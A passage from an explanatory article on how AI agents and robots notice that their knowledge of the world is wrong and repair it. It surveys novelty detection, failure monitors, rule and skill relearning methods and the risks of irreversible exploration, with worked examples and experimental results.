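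Opus 5 may have learned that method by training on similar puzzles. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and that the model improved less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. In one Witness game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The foundation had seen signs of similar training with its earlier puzzles, when Google's Gemini 3 used their code for colours in its reasoning although the prompt had never mentioned it.

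Even if agents had practised on similar games, the official scores would still be informative, because the games behind them are not public and an agent has to discover their particular rules. But like AdA's results in XLand, the scores would then be little evidence of how agents handle types of rule that the designers left out.

ARC Prize says that its games have fixed, deterministic rules and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. A player of ARC-AGI-3 also knows that it has rules to discover, so it has reason to experiment from the first move. In the altered computer tasks, an agent about to write to /workspace has a plan that has worked many times before, and it must find a reason to doubt that plan before it has reason to experiment.

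## How can an agent discover that its knowledge is wrong and repair it?

An agent has reason to doubt its plan when it observes something that should be unlikely given what it knows. It then needs to find out what changed, avoid doing damage in the meantime, and correct the knowledge that is wrong while keeping the rest. An agent can be good at one of these steps and poor at another.

### Noticing a change

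Prediction error is the most direct sign that an agent's knowledge is wrong. An agent with a model of its environment predicts what it will observe after an action and compares the prediction with the result. For example, the delivery robot predicts that a door will open when pushed, but the door stays shut.

A single failure is weak evidence that something has changed. If doors stick on 5% of pushes even when nothing has changed, a robot that treats every failed push as a change will raise a false alarm about once in 20 pushes. Two failures in a row happen by chance only once in 400, if the pushes are independent. The strength of that evidence also depends on how often doors really change. If contractors rehang one door in 1,000 between visits, two failed pushes make it 29% likely that this door is one of them, and three make it 89% likely. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open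 World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes WorldCloner, an agent that reports a change when the same rule in its model fails twice in a row.

Prediction error appears only after the robot has acted. Disagreement within an ensemble can give an earlier warning. In a familiar corridor, five models trained from different random weights might predict crossing times of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 seconds. In a strange corridor, they might predict anything from 4 to 40 seconds. But the ensemble gives no warning about the rehung door, because every model learned that doors open with a push and so makes the same wrong prediction.

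Out-of-distribution detection tests whether the input resembles the training data. One common detector compresses each camera image and then reconstructs it. The detector is trained only on familiar scenes, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar one. In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues used such a detector in a Minecraft-like game. It correctly reported the change in 56.6% of trials, but in 34.1% it raised an alarm before anything had changed.

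The simplest signal is a fall in reward. The agent in *Efficient Open-world Reinforcement Learning via Knowledge Distillation and Autonomous Rule Discovery* (Nikonova, Xue and Renz, 2023) reports a change whenever its total reward for an episode drops below a set level. This can reveal that the recipient has moved desks. But the agent has to do badly first, and it won't notice a change for the better.

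### Unusual inputs and likely failures

A policy may succeed on an unusual input, so a detector that stops the robot at every unfamiliar sight will interrupt many runs that would have succeeded. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) therefore estimates separately whether the input is unusual and whether the policy will fail. Before the robot moves, VLA-Scope uses the policy's internal representation of the first image and the instruction to estimate whether they are unusual and, if so, in which of seven ways, such as a moved camera or different lighting. While the robot works, a second model keeps updating the probability of failure based on the type of change, the policy's internal state, and features of the commands so far, such as how abruptly they vary.

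The researchers tested this on the robot policy OpenVLA in ten simulated LIBERO tasks, using 500 ordinary starting scenes and 1,400 altered ones. OpenVLA succeeded in 751 of the altered runs, or 54%. Its failure rate ranged from 27.5% when the layout changed to 77.5% when the camera moved.

They scored both parts by ROC-AUC. For the first part, this is the probability that a random altered scene gets a higher score than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The detector of unusual inputs scored 0.945. It flagged 84.6% of the altered scenes and 6.2% of the ordinary ones. Predicting failure was harder, especially early in a run of up to 220 actions:

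| Actions completed | ROC-AUC | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.685 | 59.9% | 36.1% |
| 30 | 0.768 | 58.1% | 13.9% |
| 60 | 0.850 | 70.7% | 12.5% |

By the 60th action, the robot may already have dropped the plate.

The score of 0.945 is probably too optimistic for an open world because the detector was trained on examples of the same seven kinds of change, though on different tasks. A simpler detector based only on ordinary scenes scored 0.818, which may be a better guide to performance on other kinds of change. VLA-Scope also checks for unusual inputs only at the start, so this check would miss a light that goes out halfway through.

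The share of alarms that are correct depends on how often the robot fails. In this test, 83% of the alarms at the 60th action were correct because nearly half the runs failed. If the delivery robot failed on 10% of its trips and a monitor had the same error rates, the monitor would raise about 71 correct alarms and 113 false ones in 1,000 trips. Stopping at the first alarm of any kind would be even worse, because half of the successful runs in the test had triggered at least one by the 60th action.

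Some failures give little sign of trouble. Zhu and colleagues describe policies that send lifting commands as if they had secured the object when they had not. In one failed run, nothing looked wrong at the 60th action, and the estimated risk was 42%. Soon afterwards, the robot almost stopped moving, and it never finished.

### What a confident model misses

One of WorldCloner's tests made the task easier after training. The agent had to reach a goal in a small maze with a pool of lava across the shortest route. In training, lava destroyed the agent, so it learned to go the long way round. Balloch's team then made the lava harmless.

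DreamerV2, a version of the Dreamer algorithm, never found the shortcut in 2.5 million further steps. Its world model still simulated lava as deadly, so the policy kept avoiding the lava and the model never received the observation that would have corrected it. The model's predictions along the long route were as accurate as before, which shows that low prediction error is evidence only about the places an agent goes and the actions it takes there.

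WorldCloner and an ordinary PPO agent did find the shortcut because their policies still varied slightly from run to run, but both took more than 25,000 steps to react. Goel and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in detecting changes in other characters. In their game, a rival became willing to trade but otherwise behaved as usual, so an agent could discover the change only by offering the rival a trade.

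Deliberately testing old knowledge can be worthwhile when the test is quick and safe. Suppose a robot has learned that a door is locked, but going through it would save two minutes on each of 50 deliveries a week. If there is a 1% chance each week that someone has unlocked the door, trying the handle once takes 10 seconds and saves an average of 60 seconds in the first week alone. The same calculation weighs against testing whether lava is still dangerous, because the test could destroy the robot.

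### Working out what changed

Goel's architecture draws its diagnosis from the way a plan breaks down. The agent stores facts about its surroundings and a description of each step it can take, including the conditions the step requires and the effects it should have. A planner links these steps into a route to the goal. The agent checks conditions before each step and effects afterwards, and responds according to what went wrong:

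| What goes wrong | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The planner finds no plan | Something necessary is missing or unknown | Explore unseen places and interact with other characters |
| A condition no longer holds | The stored facts are out of date | Correct the facts and plan again |
| Only some expected effects occur | The description of the step is wrong | Rewrite the description and plan again |
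| None of the effects occur | The step no longer works | Retry, look for a missing condition, try similar actions, and finally learn a new way to do the step |

Suppose trees no longer break when the agent hits them with its bare hands. The agent knows that it needs to hold a tool to break other materials, so holding one is among the first things it tries. The delivery robot could similarly diagnose a door that has been rehung to open the other way. After two pushes have no effect, it could try pulling, which is another action it can apply to a door.

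The full test used 288 changes to a game in which the agent makes a pogo stick. The developers knew 216 of them beforehand, and a separate team concealed the rest. The version of the agent without any neural networks detected the change correctly in 83.3% of trials and reached its goal in 64.4% of the games that followed. As in SAIL-ON more generally, success did not closely follow detection:

| What changed | Trials with correct detection | Later games in which the agent reached its goal |
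|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of other characters | 61.1% | 94.4% |
| Goals of other characters | 70.0% | 81.2% |
| New objects | 95.9% | 82.9% |
| Relationships between things | 96.3% | 48.4% |
| The environment as a whole | 92.2% | 41.1% |

The agent often missed changes in other characters but rarely needed to respond to them. It nearly always detected changes to the environment, yet failed in most of the games that followed. Adding a model of other characters and a reinforcement learner raised correct detections to 88.7% but lowered the success rate to 61.9%. Adding only the learner raised the success rate to 66.6%. The team ran the full test once for each version, so small differences may be due to chance.

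### Acting safely before the diagnosis

An agent that suspects a change but doesn't know the cause can continue, stop or ask for help. Let p be the probability that continuing leads to failure, C the cost of that failure, and h the cost of asking. If the person who answers can solve the problem, asking is better whenever

p·C > h.

Suppose a question takes five minutes of a porter's time. If a failed delivery takes 20 minutes to sort out, the robot should ask once the risk of failure exceeds 25%. If the failure could block a fire exit, and the owner would give up 500 minutes of work to prevent that, the robot should ask once the risk exceeds 1%. VLA-Scope's alarm threshold of 50% is too high for both cases, but an operator can change it.

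Asking also helps because the person may know what changed, and knowing this made a large difference to the language-model agents in Singh and colleagues' tests. Stopping is right only if the agent can stop safely. The robot can often take a middle course, such as pushing more gently, backing away to look at the hinges, or testing the handle. These actions are easy to undo and also help the robot diagnose the problem.

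False alarms can also do harm, because an agent that wrongly detects a change in the world may abandon a good plan and start exploring. Goel and colleagues set cautious thresholds for their neural detectors for this reason.

### Relearning one step of a plan

The last resort in Goel's architecture is an earlier method by some of the same researchers. Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022), in *RAPid-Learn*, combine a planner with reinforcement learning so that the agent relearns only the step that failed:

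1. The agent makes a plan and carries it out, checking after each step that the expected effects occurred.
2. If a step fails and the agent has already learned a replacement for it, the agent uses the replacement.
3. Otherwise, it starts learning. In each practice episode, it follows the plan up to the failed step and then tries other actions, favouring those that involve something new.
4. It earns 1,000 points for reaching a state that the failed step should have produced, or one from which the later steps can continue, provided that the planner can still find a way to the goal. If the goal is now out of reach, for instance because the agent has used up its materials, it loses 350 points. Every other action costs one point.
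5. Once the new skill works reliably, the agent stores it as the replacement for that step and resumes the plan.

In the hardest test, only a new kind of tree gave rubber. The agent had to stand one block away, place a tap next to the tree and then extract the rubber. Its planning language could not express "one block away", but the learned skill could still include the right movements. The next step of the plan also failed because the new tree was unbreakable, so the agent had to adapt again.

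The researchers compared RAPid-Learn with two agents that had learned the whole task before the change and continued training afterwards. The table shows the average number of steps each agent needed to adapt. The RAPid-Learn figure is for the fastest variant that succeeded at least 95% of the time after adapting.

| Change | RAPid-Learn | Transferred policy and values | Transferred policy only |
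|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber comes only from a new tree | 28,500 | Never adapted | Never adapted |
| Trees need an axe, and the crafting table is on fire | 4,020 | 176,000 | 808,000 |
| Trees need an axe that the agent must find | 2,350 | 98,000 | 557,000 |
| The crafting table is on fire, and the agent must find water | 4,400 | 167,000 | 790,000 |
| Trees give planks only when scraped | 1,720 | 68,600 | 193,000 |

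RAPid-Learn has much less to learn because the planner still handles everything before and after the failed step. But the method needs accurate descriptions of the other steps and a goal that stays the same. It also reacts only when the plan fails, so an agent with a working route around the lava would never look for the shortcut.

Learning does not guarantee a good repair. In a separate test of the larger architecture, the researchers designed four changes that its other methods could not handle. The reinforcement learner raised success rates from 0–5% to 10–59%.

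### Practising in a corrected model

WorldCloner repairs its model first and then uses it to retrain the policy. The model is a set of rules, each with a condition, an action and an effect. For example, a rule might be that if the agent is at the locked door with the yellow key, unlocking opens the door. After each action, the agent compares the result with its rules, and a single observation is enough to change them. If a known effect occurs in a new place, the agent widens the rule's condition to include that place. If a rule predicts the wrong effect, the agent excludes that case from the rule and adds a new rule for it.

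The agent then uses the corrected rules to simulate further experience. In the experiments, 40% of the policy's practice was simulated and 60% was real. When the simulated share was higher, the agent did not fully recover.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
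| Harmless lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

These are the real steps each agent needed, averaged over three runs. DreamerV2 needed fewer than WorldCloner when the key changed, but it made 382 million policy updates, compared with WorldCloner's 1.63 million.

WorldCloner could correct its rule about the yellow key almost at once, but its policy took nearly a million steps to adapt. One reason is that the corrected rule showed only that the yellow key no longer worked, so the agent had to explore to find out that the blue one did. Another is that the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour changes only gradually, even when it is trained with correct rules.

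### Learning what to avoid

Nikonova's agent learns rules only about its failures. Whenever it dies, it records the positions of nearby objects and its own action. A logic program then searches for rules that explain the deaths, such as "don't move up when a car is close above you". If the agent's chosen action would break a rule, it takes a random safe action instead. Training also teaches the network to avoid the forbidden action.

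In a game about crossing seven lanes of traffic, the researchers changed the speed or direction of the cars in 900 ways. The agent's score dropped slightly and soon recovered, while agents using DQN and PPO did much worse after most changes and did not recover within 1,000 episodes. The rule about nearby cars remains true whichever way the traffic flows. New levels of Super Mario Bros looked too different for the old knowledge to help much, though the agent still learned them faster than the DQN and PPO agents did. The rules cover only immediate deaths, so the agent can't learn to avoid a move that traps it several steps later.

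### Learning from work already done

*π*0.6* (2025) describes RECAP, a method by which large robot policies learn from deployment. It starts with a vision-language-action model trained on demonstrations. The robot then attempts its tasks, and a person sometimes takes over to correct it.

A second network, the value function, estimates at each moment how well the run will turn out. An action's advantage is how much better or worse the outcome was than this estimate. Suppose the estimated chance of success is 60%. If a new grip raises it to 80%, the advantage is about +0.2, and if a slip lowers it to 30%, the advantage is about −0.3. RECAP turns the advantage into a yes-or-no label that the policy receives as an extra input. This label serves the same purpose as the quality labels in π₀.₇'s prompts.

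This approach needs no symbols or planner, so it suits tasks such as folding laundry, where nobody could write down the conditions and effects of every movement. But it needs a series of runs on a real robot, people to supervise them, and another round of training. This makes it useful for correcting recurring weaknesses, but too slow to help a robot open the rehung door the same day.

### Revising a policy by reading the source code

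If the environment is a program, an agent can read what changed. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of various games and simulations. Codex wrote each policy as an ordinary program, which then played by itself and had access only to the information a normal player would have.

The researchers then changed the games and let the agent revise each program once, without playing. It had the old program, a description of the new task and the source code. Success rates before and after the revision were:

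| Change | Old program | After one revision |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a key and a door with a smaller field of view | 0% | 100% |
| Avoiding moving obstacles in a larger room | 83.7% | 100% |
| Avoiding moving obstacles in a small room with random starts | 15.3% | 100% |
| A StarCraft battle, 8 units against 9, with longer sight | 97.7% | 71.3% |
| The same battle with shorter sight | 4.0% | 1.7% |
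| A battle of 10 units against 11 | Could not run | 94.3% |
| A battle of 27 units against 30 | Could not run | 0% |

The source code specifies what a smaller field of view contains, so the agent could correct its map-reading completely. But the code doesn't directly show which tactics are good in a large battle. In the battle with longer sight, the revision also damaged a program that had been working well. A few test games might have exposed that mistake.

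When the agent could test its programs while writing them, it still needed little practice on many tasks. It reached 80% success at finding the key and door after an average of 1,789 steps, compared with 400,000 for DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer. It needed more practice for physical control, taking about 530,000 steps on a simulated two-legged walker, not far below PPO's 633,000. In one revision, the agent studied the walker's falls and lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 in two rules, after which the walker stayed upright.

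Zhang and colleagues caution that policies become unreliable if the code differs from the real environment. The delivery robot might read the new settings of an electronic door lock, but it would have no updated file to read when a hinge wears out. An outdated floor plan could lead it to replace a correct route with a wrong one.

### How much new interaction each repair needs

| Method | What the agent repairs | New interaction |
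|---|---|---|
| Goel's architecture | Facts, descriptions of steps or a single skill | Often a few actions, with longer practice as a last resort |
| RAPid-Learn | One step of a plan | About 1,700 to 28,500 steps |
| WorldCloner | A rule, then the whole policy | One observation for the rule, then 83,000 to 1,070,000 steps |
| Nikonova's agent | Rules about fatal actions, and the policy | At least ten deaths of the same kind for a rule |
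| RECAP | The weights of a robot policy | Real robot runs with human corrections |
| One revision from source code | A program | None |

The step counts come from different games, so they are only rough evidence that an agent needs less experience to repair its knowledge when it can isolate what is wrong. Rapid motor adaptation needs even less, half a second of movement, because it only selects among skills the policy already has.

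### Keeping what still holds

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a neural network stores many skills in the same weights. Suppose one weight, w, sets how hard the robot pulls on doors. The old building needs w = 2 and the new one needs w = 4. Training only in the new building minimises (w − 4)², so w moves to 4 and the robot pulls too hard when it returns to the old building.

A common remedy is to mix old recordings into the new training, but that may not be enough by itself. If the correct w is 2 in one building and 4 in the other, minimising (w − 2)² + (w − 4)² gives w = 3, which is wrong in both. The network also needs an input that distinguishes the buildings, such as the look of the handle, so that it can learn a different force for each.

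RAPid-Learn avoids the conflict by storing each new skill separately. It still tries the original step first, so it returns to its original behavior if the trees go back to normal. WorldCloner changes only the rules that a new observation contradicts, although retraining can still overwrite what its policy network had learned. Nikonova's agent discards its recorded failures when it detects a change, in case they contradict the new ones. Nikonova and colleagues acknowledge that updating only the invalid rules would be better.

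A network can also lose its ability to learn, which is called loss of plasticity. For example, suppose a unit outputs max(0, x + b), where x lies between 0 and 3. If earlier training has pushed b to −5, the sum is always negative and the unit always outputs 0. A small change to b doesn't affect the output, so the learning algorithm gets no signal to adjust it. As more units get stuck at 0, the network has less capacity to adapt to the next change in its environment. Developers can restart idle units with new random weights or penalise extreme weights during training. Training a new network for each failed step, as RAPid-Learn does, also avoids the problem.

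### Errors that cannot be undone

Suppose an agent explores by trying unfamiliar actions, and one trial in ten does permanent damage, such as sending the robot down a stairwell. If the trials are independent, the chance of surviving n of them is 0.9ⁿ:

| Trials | Chance of surviving all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

Much smaller risks also add up over many steps. RAPid-Learn's quickest repair took 1,720 steps. If each step had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing permanent damage, a robot would have only an 18% chance of completing that repair undamaged. For a 90% chance, the risk would have to fall to about 1 in 16,000 per step.

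The agent can stop exploring once it finds the repair. If each trial has a probability s of revealing the repair and a separate probability d of doing permanent damage, the chance of finding the repair first is s/(s + d). With d = 1/10, this is 67% for an agent whose guesses are right one time in five, and 9% for one whose guesses are right one time in 100. Doubling s improves the odds as much as halving d, so a good diagnosis, which raises s, reduces the risk of permanent damage as well as saving time.

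The experiments on repair mostly avoid this problem by letting the agent start again. In RAPid-Learn, the agent learns from a 350-point penalty not to waste essential materials, but only after it has wasted some during practice. Nikonova's agent ignores a fatal combination until it has seen it ten times. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that real environments may not let an agent interact easily and then reset.

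When a reset is impossible, the robot can try reversible actions first and practise irreversible ones in a simulator. A monitor that stopped seven out of ten damaging trials in time would also raise the chance of surviving ten trials from 35% to 74%, though the chance of surviving 50 would still be only 22%.

### Must the procedure for adapting be complete and correct?

The procedure an agent uses to find and repair its errors can be seen as part of its policy knowledge. It determines what counts as a surprise, which explanations the agent considers and which repairs it tries, and any of these can be wrong for the agent's world. For example, WorldCloner assumes that the available actions and the task stay the same. Nikonova's agent describes danger by the direction and distance of objects, so it couldn't form a rule about a floor that is slippery only in the morning. Goel and colleagues call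 an agent's means of representing the world "a hard limit" on the novelties it can capture, and they accept that designers must anticipate novelty to some extent. A second procedure could revise the first, but it would also rely on assumptions.

The other answer is that a repair procedure can work in far more environments than the policy it repairs. Suppose the robot carries ten keys. If the lock is replaced with one that a different key opens, the policy "use the yellow key" fails, but the procedure "try each key until one turns" still works without any knowledge of the new lock. Most of the robot's guesses can be wrong, because it finds out at once whether each key turns. A fixed policy with a memory can contain such a procedure. Ye and colleagues' regret bounds for agents that can interact after deployment rely on similar trial and elimination.

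The second answer depends on the agent getting feedback and being able to try again after a mistake. If the lock jams after three wrong keys, trying the ten keys in a random order succeeds only 30% of the time. If the door now needs a badge, no key will work, and after trying all ten the robot does better to ask someone than to try them again.
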